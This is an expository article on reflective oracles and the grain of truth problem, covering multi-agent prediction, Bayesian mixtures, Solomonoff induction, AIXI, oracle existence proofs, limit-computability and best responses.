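# Reflective oracles: how agents can predict one another, and why they must share an oracle first

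## Why it is hard for agents to predict one another

Game theory studies situations in which the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Each agent has to predict the others while they try to predict it. Textbooks usually deal with this circularity by assuming that everybody already plays an equilibrium. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that offers a different solution. It lets idealised agents reason about one another with ordinary probability theory, as long as they all consult the same oracle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California) and at UC Berkeley described it in 2015. The problem it addresses is older, and most of it can be explained with two players who each have a coin.

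### Two programs that run each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose in *Reflective Oracles* that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code.

Two programs can't predict each other just by running each other. If program A starts by running B, and B starts by running A, the simulations nest forever and neither program ever picks a side of the coin. Faster hardware does not help, because no level of the simulation finishes. A could stop at a fixed depth, but the innermost copy would then have to guess, and A's prediction would be only as accurate as that guess.

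Even if A could predict B without running it, which would avoid the loop, there would still be a contradiction. Both programs are deterministic, so A shows either heads or tails. Suppose it shows heads. B predicts this and shows tails, but A predicts B's choice and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out tails. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore's statement that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

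Giving the players a halting oracle does not help either. A halting oracle is an imaginary black box that determines whether a given program ever stops. It works only for ordinary programs, and the opponent is now a program with a halting oracle.

Classical game theory lets players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy, and in the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players show heads half the time. This solution is consistent. But in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that the solution works by telling the agents what their world looks like. They ask for agents that learn it.

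### Prediction by mixing hypotheses

The standard model of a learner is Bayesian. The agent begins with a countable list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, its hypothesis class. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible history of observations. The agent also gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one. It then predicts with the weighted average, or mixture:

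ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here x is a history and ξ(x) is the probability that the agent assigns to it in advance. After seeing x, the agent changes the weight of hypothesis i to w_i·ν_i(x)/ξ(x), so hypotheses that gave x a higher probability gain weight relative to the others. Suppose a hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and correctly predicts every bit with certainty, while nearly all the remaining weight is on the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. After 20 rounds the two have about equal weight, and after 30 the first has about a thousand times as much as the second.

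Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the mixture ξ(x) is at least w_i·ν_i(x) for every history x and every i. This property is called dominance, and it limits the agent's prediction errors. In each round, the agent's log-loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened. Its total loss over a history is log₂(1/ξ(x)), which by dominance exceeds the loss of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/w_i). For a hypothesis of prior weight 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits in total over any number of rounds, so over a million rounds it averages at most 0.00002 bits per round. If that hypothesis is deterministic and true, the agent gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less in at most 20 rounds.

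The guarantee does not cover anything outside the class. A single agent facing nature can perhaps ignore this limit by assuming that its class contains the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant call that assumption a technical convenience. With several agents, the assumption is much stronger and may even be inconsistent, because the true environment now includes strategies that the other agents derived from their own classes.

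### The grain of truth

For each player, the game and all the other players' strategies together form a single thing to learn, called the player's subjective environment. The player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives this environment positive probability. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) introduced this idea and proved that players with such priors in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict the play and end up close to an equilibrium. The proof requires only that each player give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability. This slightly weaker condition is called absolute continuity, and dominance implies it.

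Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of the grim-trigger strategies g_t, where t is a whole number or infinity. A player using g_t for a finite t cooperates up to round t and defects from then on, but if the opponent defects earlier, the player defects forever after that. A player using g_∞ cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever.

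A player whose prior puts positive weight on every g_t can work out its best response as follows. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect in every later round, so the player should too. Until then, both players have cooperated in every round, so the player only has to choose when to defect first. Each choice, including never, is one of the g_t. The best response to any belief over the g_t is therefore also one of the g_t.

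An example with made-up payoffs shows how the weights matter. Suppose each player gets 3 a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If a player puts almost all its weight on two hypotheses, g_10 and g_∞, its best choice depends on how likely it thinks g_10 is. Above about 90 percent, it does better to defect first, in round 10, which is g_9. Below that, it does better to keep cooperating unless the other player defects, which is g_∞. Two players with quite different priors can therefore choose different strategies, even when each has the other's strategy among its hypotheses.

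However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) to the class destroys this property. With the same payoffs, suppose the player assigns 80 percent probability to g_10 and 20 percent to tit-for-tat. A good plan is to cooperate for ten rounds, then defect in round 11, when g_10 would defect anyway. If the opponent cooperates in that round, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player cooperates again from round 12 to restore mutual cooperation. Counted from round 10, this plan is worth about 15.3, compared with 14.9 for the best strategy in the enlarged class. The plan is neither a grim trigger, since it returns to cooperation, nor tit-for-tat, since it defects unprovoked. The class would therefore have to include it too, and opponents who might play it would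 require new best responses in turn. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

### Why not allow every strategy?

Starting with a class that contains all strategies would prevent best responses from falling outside it, but it would leave the learner without a usable prior.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the number of possible strategies, which is too large for a prior to give every one positive weight. Even for a player that observes nothing and picks 0 or 1 in each round, a deterministic strategy is an infinite sequence of bits. There are as many of these sequences as there are real numbers, so they are uncountable, meaning that no list contains them all. A prior can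 give positive weight to only countably many strategies, since at most ten can have weight 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on.

A predictor that is not a mixture cannot dominate all the strategies either. For any predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing in each round the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. That probability is at most one half, so the predictor gives the first n bits together a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The strategy that plays exactly this sequence gives them probability one. As n grows, the ratio of the predictor's probability to the strategy's falls below any fixed positive fraction, and the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit in every round.

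### Classes made of programs

A natural compromise is to allow only the strategies that programs can carry out. Programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many of them. To allow for random behaviour, the theory uses probabilistic Turing machines, which are idealised programs that can also toss fair coins. Such a machine reads the history and produces the next symbol, and its probability of producing each symbol is its prediction.

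Some machines can run forever without printing anything. For example, a machine might print 1 with probability 0.5, print 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise run forever, so its output probabilities add up to only 0.8. A probability assignment whose total may be less than 1 is called a semimeasure. We cannot simply exclude these machines, because no program can tell which machines always answer and which sometimes do not.

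It also matters how well a program can get hold of a number, such as a probability. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish several grades:

- A number is *estimable* if a program can compute it to any precision requested in advance. Ask for an error below one in a thousand, and the program stops with an answer that good.
- It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below. The probability that a given machine halts is like this: run the machine for longer and longer on more and more coin tosses, and the tally of halting runs can only rise.
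- It is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it, possibly going up and down on the way, with no known bound on the error at any stage. Leike and colleagues compare this to an anytime algorithm, which one may stop whenever one likes for a preliminary answer.

Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, is the mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It is in a sense the broadest predictor that programs can define. In a common version, a program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program has weight 2⁻²⁰ and the earlier arithmetic applies. AIXI, an agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extends this to decisions. It uses a similar mixture over environments that react to its actions, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward.

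Solomonoff's predictor uses a mixture, ξ, over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) notes that this mixture is itself a member of that class, which means that a program can approximate the probability it gives to any whole history from below. But prediction requires the probability of the next symbol given the history, which is ξ(history plus symbol) divided by ξ(history). As the approximations to these two numbers increase, their ratio may rise or fall. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these conditional probabilities need not be lower semicomputable.

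The less-likely-bit trick shows that Solomonoff's predictions cannot be estimable either. If they were, a program could repeatedly estimate them to within a small error and output the bit that came out less likely. This program would be one of Solomonoff's hypotheses, with some positive weight w, so the predictor's total loss on its output could never exceed log₂(1/w) bits. But the predictor would lose close to a bit or more in every round, which would eventually exceed that bound. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) proves more generally that no estimable semimeasure dominates all computable probability distributions. Similarly, no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable distributions.

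AIXI has the same difficulty, because Wyeth and Hutter place it at a higher level of incomputability than the environments in its hypothesis class. If two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment that contains an AIXI, and that environment is outside its hypothesis class. Each may still predict the other's moves as well as any program, since the loss bound holds against every hypothesis in the class even if the true environment is not in it. But the theorems showing that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is in the class.

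*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a repair that fails. Solomonoff induction needs a halting oracle to skip programs that loop. The repair replaces it with a weaker oracle, which returns the output of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and may return either value for a program that loops. This oracle also answers queries about programs that call it. One such program queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer, so no answer is correct. The program and the oracle are in the same position as the two players in Matching Pennies.

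### The problem, stated exactly

Wyeth and colleagues put the grain of truth problem in terms of a class of strategies and a class of games. A player may meet any game from the one class and any opponents from the other. Whatever it meets, two conditions must hold:

1. The player's prior gives positive probability to its subjective environment (or at least satisfies absolute continuity).
2. Some strategy that is a best response to that prior belongs to the class of strategies.

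The second condition applies to every player, and so each player's best response is something that the others already considered possible.

Small solutions are easy to find. If each player's class contains only its strategy from the same Nash equilibrium, both conditions hold, but the players have nothing left to learn. The grim triggers do better, but only for one game, which the players know in advance. It is hard to find a large class, such as one that includes every computable strategy, that also contains the best responses to beliefs spread over the class. For a long time, results suggested that this might be impossible. Nachbar (1996) found a potential conflict between predicting well and optimising, and Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, described simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other. A solution requires programs that can compute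 best responses to mixtures over programs of their own kind, and reflective oracles make this possible by allowing some of the oracle's answers to be random.

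## How a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use it

A reflective oracle answers yes-or-no questions about what a program is likely to output. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle while it runs. The simplest case is a program that outputs a single bit, 0 or 1.

### The definition

A query to the oracle has three parts: a program T, a history x that T receives as input, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. Roughly, the query means "When T runs on x, does it output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no. It may choose its reply at random, independently each time, even if a program repeats the same query. The probabilities of replying 1 to each query therefore describe an oracle completely.

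Most such lists would be wrong about the programs. An oracle is reflective if, for every program T and history x, there is a cutoff q with the following properties:

- q is at least the probability that T outputs 1 on x, and at most 1 minus the probability that T outputs 0 on x.
- The oracle always replies 1 if p is below q.
- The oracle always replies 0 if p is above q.
- If p equals q, the oracle may reply 1 with any probability.

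The probabilities in the first condition are for T running with this same oracle. The oracle's replies affect T's behavior, which in turn restricts the replies, so it is not obvious that any oracle satisfies the definition.

If T always halts with an output, the two bounds on q are equal, and q is the probability that T outputs 1. For a program that ignores the oracle and outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0.69 and 0 at threshold 0.71, and it may answer either at 0.7.

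The lower and upper bounds on the cutoff differ when T might run forever. For the earlier machine, which prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise prints nothing, the cutoff can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If the cutoff is 0.6, the oracle answers as if the machine printed 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

Wyeth and colleagues call this kind of oracle a step reflective oracle because its reply drops from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold rises. Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which would let the oracle randomise at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 in the last example. The two definitions agree for programs that always halt.

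### A program that does the opposite of the prediction

The weaker oracle of the previous section failed on a program that queries the oracle about itself and then outputs the opposite of the reply. A reflective oracle can deal with this program. Let T query the oracle about T, with an empty history and threshold 0.5, and let it output 0 if the reply is 1, and 1 if the reply is 0. (T can put its own source code into the query by a standard technique called quining.)

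The oracle cannot always give T the same reply. If it always replied 1, T would always output 0, so its cutoff would be 0. The threshold 0.5 is above that cutoff, so the oracle should have replied 0. If it always replied 0, T would always output 1, so its cutoff would be 1 and the oracle should have replied 1.

The oracle must therefore randomise, which it may do only if T's cutoff is exactly 0.5. T always halts, so its cutoff is the probability that it outputs 1, which is the probability that the oracle replies 0. Every reflective oracle must then answer this query with 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5.

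Nothing depends on the threshold being one half. If T uses threshold 0.7 instead, we can try out different probabilities for the reply 1:

| Probability that the oracle replies 1 | Probability that T outputs 1 | What the definition then requires at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always reply 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always reply 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | any reply, in any proportion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | always reply 0 |
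| 1 | 0 | always reply 0 |

Only the row with 0.3 is consistent. If the oracle replies 1 with probability 0.3, T outputs 1 with probability 0.7. That equals the cutoff, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

A program can't make the oracle wrong by repeating its query. Suppose it queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 0.5, then outputs 1 if both replies are 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. Again, neither fixed reply works. If the oracle replies 1 with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − a)², because the replies are independent. This must equal 0.5, so a is about 0.293. The exact value is irrational, which is one reason the definition allows any real number as a reply probability.

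### Why a reflective oracle exists

For each of these programs, we had to find only one number. A reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries correctly at once, including queries about programs that query the oracle about each other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. A graph for the 0.7 program shows the idea behind the proof.

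The horizontal axis of a graph can show a, the probability that the oracle replies 1, and the vertical axis the reply probabilities that the definition then permits. The only permitted value is 1 when a is below 0.3 and 0 when a is above it. At exactly 0.3, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, so the graph includes a vertical line joining the two parts. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, on which the permitted value equals a, and they meet at 0.3. If the oracle had to give a fixed reply at the cutoff, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would not meet the diagonal anywhere.

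The full proof does the same for all queries together.

A candidate consists of two infinite lists of numbers from 0 to 1. The first gives a reply probability for every query, and the second gives a guess at the cutoff of every program. In the proof, a partly finished run also counts as a program, with the contents of its memory as part of its description, so the second list includes a guess for every intermediate state of every run.

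Each candidate has a set of permitted revisions. If the candidate's guess for a program is above the threshold in a query, the revised reply probability for that query must be 1. If the guess is below the threshold, the revised probability must be 0. If the guess equals the threshold, the revised probability can be any value from 0 to 1.

The revised guesses come from looking one step ahead:

- If the program halts with output 1 or 0, its revised guess is that number.
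- If its next step is an ordinary computation, it takes over the guess for the state that follows.
- If it tosses a coin, its revised guess is the average of the guesses for the two possible next states.
- If it queries the oracle, its revised guess is also an average over two next states, weighted by the candidate's probabilities for the two replies.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, gives conditions under which some candidate is one of its own permitted revisions. The candidates must form a convex and compact set. Convexity means that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate, which is true here because the entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Compactness means, roughly, that every infinite sequence of candidates contains a subsequence that converges to a candidate. The set is compact because it is a product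 of closed intervals.

Each candidate must also have a nonempty, convex set of permitted revisions. Every entry of a revision is either fixed or free to be anything from 0 to 1, so the set meets both conditions. Finally, if a sequence of candidates converges and a matching sequence of their revisions converges too, the limit of the revisions must be a permitted revision of the limit candidate. If a program's guesses converge to a number above the threshold, they are all above it from some point on, so the revised reply probabilities are all 1 from that point, and their limit is 1, as required. If the guesses converge to the threshold itself, any limit is permitted.

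If a candidate is its own revision, induction on the number of steps n shows that its guess for a program is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 within n steps. The same induction shows that the guess is at most 1 minus the probability that the program outputs 0 within n steps. Letting n grow gives the two bounds in the definition, so the guesses are valid cutoffs and the reply probabilities describe a reflective oracle.

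A more concrete method for a finite set of queries takes the oracle's replies from a Nash equilibrium. The programs in these queries may ask the oracle only about queries in the set, and each may do so at most B times. For n queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players.

The 0.7 program makes one query, so its game has three players. The main player gets 0.7 for choosing 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 1 when a second player, the copy, chooses 0, and nothing when the copy chooses 1. The third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy, with payoffs that force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. If that probability is a, the main player's expected payoff for choosing 1 is 1 − a. In equilibrium this must equal 0.7, so a is 0.3, the same reply probability as before. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can thus produce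 the oracle's replies to a suitable finite set of queries.

### Many oracles satisfy the definition

The theorem guarantees that at least one reflective oracle exists, but there are many. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs the reply. If the oracle always gives the same reply, whether 1 or 0, the program's output makes that reply correct. Replying 1 half the time also works, since the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Any other reply probability fails. In a graph like the one above, the diagonal now meets the permitted values at three points.

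Each of these three solutions is part of some complete reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show this by considering a group of programs that query the oracle only about members of the group. Any consistent set of replies about the group can be extended to a reflective oracle for all programs. The extension cannot change the replies already chosen, because no program in the group depends on anything outside it. Since more than one set of replies can be consistent, different oracles can lead to different equilibria when the programs are players in a game.

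Programs that run forever leave the oracle even more freedom. If a program outputs nothing on any history, its bounds are 0 and 1, so the oracle can give it any cutoff in between, and a different one after each history. Wyeth and colleagues point out that these cutoffs can therefore encode any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits. For each distribution, there is a reflective oracle whose cutoff for the program after each history is the probability that the next bit is 1, so a program with access to that oracle can compute the distribution. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are only countably many programs.

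One could even choose a distribution that is certain to produce a particular uncomputable sequence, such as one whose nth bit records whether the nth ordinary program halts. A program with the matching oracle could read the sequence bit by bit. What a program can learn from a reflective oracle therefore depends heavily on which oracle it uses.

### Completion

The cutoffs also complete the semimeasure of a program that sometimes fails to answer, turning it into a full probability distribution. Completion gives output 1 the probability q, the cutoff, and output 0 the probability 1 − q. In the example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, a cutoff of 0.6 divides the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, because q is at least the program's original probability of 1, and 1 − q is at least its original probability of 0.

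The division can be arbitrary, and it depends on the program's text as well as its behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle may complete two programs differently even though they have the same semimeasure. For example, two programs that both run forever may have cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9.

A program can find any cutoff by binary search. Suppose the cutoff q is 0.6. The search first tries threshold 0.5 and gets the reply 1, so q is at least 0.5. It then tries 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and gets the reply 0. The next thresholds are 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.59375, with replies 0, 1 and 1. After these five queries, q must lie between 0.59375 and 0.625. Each further query halves the range, so twenty queries in total determine q to within about one millionth.

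The search still works if it tests the cutoff itself as a threshold. If q is 0.5, for example, the first reply may be random. If that reply is 1, the search continues above 0.5, gets the reply 0 every time, and converges on 0.5 from above. If the first reply is 0, it converges from below.

The search never runs the program whose cutoff it is looking for. It only names the program in its queries, so it works even if the program would run forever. The search can therefore estimate completed probabilities for any program with access to the oracle.

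Completion can also turn a program that may run forever into one that almost surely answers and that outputs 1 with exactly the completed probability. In their work on reflective Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues do this by adding a coin toss to each step of the binary search. On heads, the new program outputs the oracle's reply at the current threshold. On tails, it moves to the next threshold and tosses again. The search takes two tosses on average. For a cutoff of 0.6, the replies along the search are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.6. The program stops at the nth digit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + …, which is 0.6.

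### How the definition developed

Reflective oracles grew out of work on logic. In November 2014, *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014) proposed a way for agents to reason about equally powerful agents, using a kind of self-referential truth predicate, a formula that expresses whether other formulas are true. Paul Christiano commented that a version in computer science terms might be easier to follow, and that he and Scott Aaronson had discussed one in March 2013.

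Fallenstein then replaced the logic with programs that query an oracle. *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), Jessica Taylor's summary of the forum posts from this period, describes how the treatment of non-halting programs changed. At first, the oracle replied 0 about any program that failed to halt with at least one possible oracle. This made it awkward to build a predictor like Solomonoff's, which runs programs that might never halt. It took a separate post to show how to protect the predictor's queries from such programs.

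*Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) removed the difficulty by introducing completion in January 2015, following a discussion with Christiano. The oracle treats every program as if it produced an endless stream of bits, and it fills in the probabilities wherever the real output stops. A predictor can then pick a program at random, run it, and let the oracle fill any gaps. The oracle in *Multibit reflective oracles* answers queries about whole strings of bits, but queries about one bit later turned out to be enough if they also specify the bits that came before, as the history x does in the definition above.

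Two papers followed in 2015. *Reflective Oracles* states its main definition only for programs that halt with probability one and covers other programs in an appendix. The paper on reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI uses the version with histories.

Wyeth and colleagues later extended the definition to programs that output symbols from any finite alphabet. Their definition requires the cutoffs of all the symbols to add up to one. Without this requirement, a program that never halts and has three possible outputs could have a cutoff of 0.5 for each symbol, for a total of 1.5. The existence proof still works if the list of guesses contains a full probability distribution for each program instead of a single number.

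The symbols also have types. A player's program should output an action, while the program for a game should output what the players observe. One oracle handles both types, and its cutoffs add up to one within each type. Separate oracles for actions and observations would not work, because each would have to answer queries about programs that use the other. If a program outputs a symbol of the wrong type, the oracle treats this like a failure to halt.

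### Approaching an oracle by computation

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, and no method can compute one to a precision requested in advance. If one could, a program could use it to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle replies 1 about that same program at threshold 0.5. The program could then output 0 if the estimate was above one half, and 1 otherwise. It never consults the oracle and tosses no coins, so its output is certain, and a reflective oracle's reply about it must be certain too. The reply probability is therefore 0 or 1, and the estimate is accurate enough to show which. The program would then always output the opposite of the oracle's reply, but a reflective oracle's reply must match the program's output.

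Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their proof describes a program whose guesses converge to one.

The program first numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it considers partial oracles that answer only the first k queries, with reply probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are finitely many of these, so the program can test each one. It runs every program named in the first k queries for k steps, using the partial oracle's replies, and adds up the probabilities of each output. A run that takes longer, or that makes a query outside the list, counts as having no output. The calculation also includes a small allowance for rounding, so the totals underestimate the true probabilities. A partial oracle fails the test only if these underestimates contradict its replies. For example, it fails if a program's total for output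 1 is above the query's threshold but the partial oracle does not always reply 1.

Once the program has a partial oracle that passes, it looks for one at the next stage that also passes and changes none of the earlier reply probabilities by more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If there isn't one, it tries a different partial oracle at an earlier stage.

The search cannot run out of options, because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's replies to the first k queries gives a partial oracle that passes at stage k, and these rounded versions form an infinite path through the search. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search can revise its choice at each stage only finitely many times before settling on one. The reply probabilities converge, the underestimates rise to the true output probabilities, and the limit is a reflective oracle. Which reflective oracle the search reaches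 can depend on how the program numbers the queries and the order in which it tries the partial oracles.

Some reflective oracles cannot be reached this way, because they encode distributions that no program can approach even in the limit. The construction with a program that never halts shows that such oracles exist.

Leike and colleagues show that no single program can decide which ordinary programs halt by using whichever reflective oracle it is given. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. A program could then determine whether the guesses for a given reply would ever again move by more than a small amount, because that depends on whether a search halts. It could wait until the guesses had settled and compute the reply to within 1/3, which would lead to the contradiction from the start of this subsection. Some reflective oracles do contain the answers to the halting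 problem, but being reflective does not guarantee it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within any chosen ε of the best expected reward is. So a limit-computable reflective oracle is easier to approximate than AIXI, the standard ideal agent, even though the oracle must answer queries about programs that use it.

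Leike and colleagues call their results purely theoretical, but suggest that the existence of computable approximations could lead to practical methods. This seems optimistic, because convergence with no known rate is a very weak guarantee. Somebody who stops the search after a year has a partial oracle that has passed a finite number of tests, and a longer search might discard it. The search also grows quickly. To move from stage 10 to stage 11, where the oracle answers only eleven queries, it may have to consider up to three values for each of the ten earlier replies and 2,049 values for the new one, or about 120 million combinations.

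Fallenstein and colleagues presented reflective Solomonoff induction only as a step towards a theory of very intelligent systems that reason about each other. They acknowledged that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what another predictor's program will output.

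## The case that the problem is solved

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that giving all agents the same reflective oracle would solve the grain of truth problem in full generality. MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2016), which called the problem a longstanding one in game theory and declared it resolved. Wyeth and colleagues later rebuilt the argument and repaired parts of it. They show that programs using the oracle can compute the world an agent faces, the agent's best response to that world, and a predictor that dominates every strategy such programs can carry out.

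### The reflective class

The definitions here all use one reflective oracle, O. A strategy gives a probability for each action a player could take next, based on the player's history, which is everything the player has done and seen so far. An environment gives probabilities for what the player sees next, including a reward between 0 and 1, based on that history and the action the player has just chosen. The reflective class of strategies contains every strategy that a program with access to O can carry out, and the reflective class of environments contains every environment that such a program can generate.

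A prior needs a list of hypotheses, and completion makes the list easy to write because it turns every program into exactly one strategy. This works even for a program that often runs forever, because the oracle fills in the missing probability. A list of all programs is therefore a list of all the strategies in the class, with many repetitions. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that no program can produce such a list for the computable probability distributions. Such a program would have to leave out every program that sometimes fails to answer, and no program can recognise them all.

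For any reflective oracle O, the reflective class contains every computable strategy. It also contains strategies that no ordinary program can carry out, such as the universal predictor described below. The class is still countable, so a prior can give every member positive weight. If O is limit-computable, every strategy in the class is too.

### The world an agent faces

An agent in a game chooses an action and then observes something, perhaps only its own reward. It never sees the other players' programs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the game is a program and the other players use strategies from the class, a program with access to O can estimate the agent's subjective environment. They prove this by building that program from the programs for the game and the strategies.

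The recipe starts from complete histories, which include everything that every player did and saw. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and all the game's responses. Many complete histories look the same to one agent, and adding up their probabilities gives the probability of what that agent has seen. To predict the next observation, the program computes the probability of what the agent has seen with that observation added, then divides it by the probability of what the agent has seen so far.

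For example, suppose a game begins by sending player 2 a private signal, red or blue, with equal probability. Player 2's strategy is to show heads in each round with probability 0.9 if the signal was red and 0.3 if it was blue. Player 1 sees only the coins, so for player 1 the probability of heads in the first round is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the probability of heads in both of the first two rounds is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45. After seeing heads in the first round, player 1 should therefore expect heads in the second with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

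Player 1's own strategy does not affect this calculation. The probability that it makes its own moves multiplies both 0.45 and 0.6, so it cancels. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for games in general. This matters because a player must know its environment before choosing a strategy. If the environment depended on that strategy, the definition of a best response would be circular.

The arithmetic involves only finite sums, products and division by positive numbers, so a program that can estimate the inputs can also estimate the result. It can estimate the strategies by using the oracle in the binary search on cutoffs. If the game is an ordinary program that always answers, it can estimate the game's outcome probabilities without the oracle, by running the game on more and more sequences of coin tosses and adding up the probability of the sequences that lead to each outcome. Once these totals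 sum to 0.999, each is within 0.001 of the true probability.

The argument is essentially the same if the game itself consults O. An agent that doesn't know which game it is playing can take every environment in the reflective class as a hypothesis. Its subjective environment is still in that class, so the agent doesn't need to know how many other players there are, or that there are any. The class also covers colluding opponents, since its environments can make their moves depend on each other in any way that a program with the oracle can generate.

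### Best responses and ties

The agent can now estimate its environment, and it needs to find the action with the highest value. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Wyeth and colleagues rescale this total to lie between 0 and 1.

A program with access to O can estimate values by looking a finite number of rounds ahead. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one, all the rounds after the first 66 make up less than a thousandth of the total weight, so ignoring them causes only a small error. The program considers every possible sequence of actions and observations over those 66 rounds. Even with two actions and two observations, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences, but the theory places no limit on computing time.

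Estimates alone are not enough to choose the best action. Suppose two actions have exactly the same value. A program that keeps improving its estimates until it can tell which is higher will never stop. If it instead stops once the estimates are within a millionth of each other, it will sometimes pick a slightly worse action. The resulting strategy would be nearly optimal, but the grain of truth problem requires a best response that is itself in the class.

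The solution is to turn the comparison into a question about a program. Write V(a) and V(b) for the two values, and let T be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and outputs 0 otherwise. The values lie between 0 and 1, so this expression does too, and it is above one half exactly when a is better than b. The agent queries the oracle about T at threshold 1/2. It plays a if the reply is 1 and b if the reply is 0.

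| V(a) | V(b) | Probability that T outputs 1 | Oracle's reply | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | always 1 | a |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | always 0 | b |
| 0.500001 | 0.5 | 0.5000005 | always 1 | a |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 or 0, possibly at random | a or b |

In the last row, the oracle may reply in any way, but both actions are then best responses. A difference of one millionth still gives a definite reply, as would any smaller nonzero difference.

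T has to output 1 with exactly this probability, even though it can only estimate it. T can toss coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 while improving its estimate of the probability. It stops once it can tell which of the two numbers is larger, and outputs 1 if the random number is smaller. The two are equal with probability zero, so T almost surely stops. This method doesn't require determining whether V(a) and V(b) are equal.

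If there are more than two actions, the agent compares the first with the second, then the winner with the third, and so on, using one query for each comparison. The final winner has the highest value, however the oracle breaks ties.

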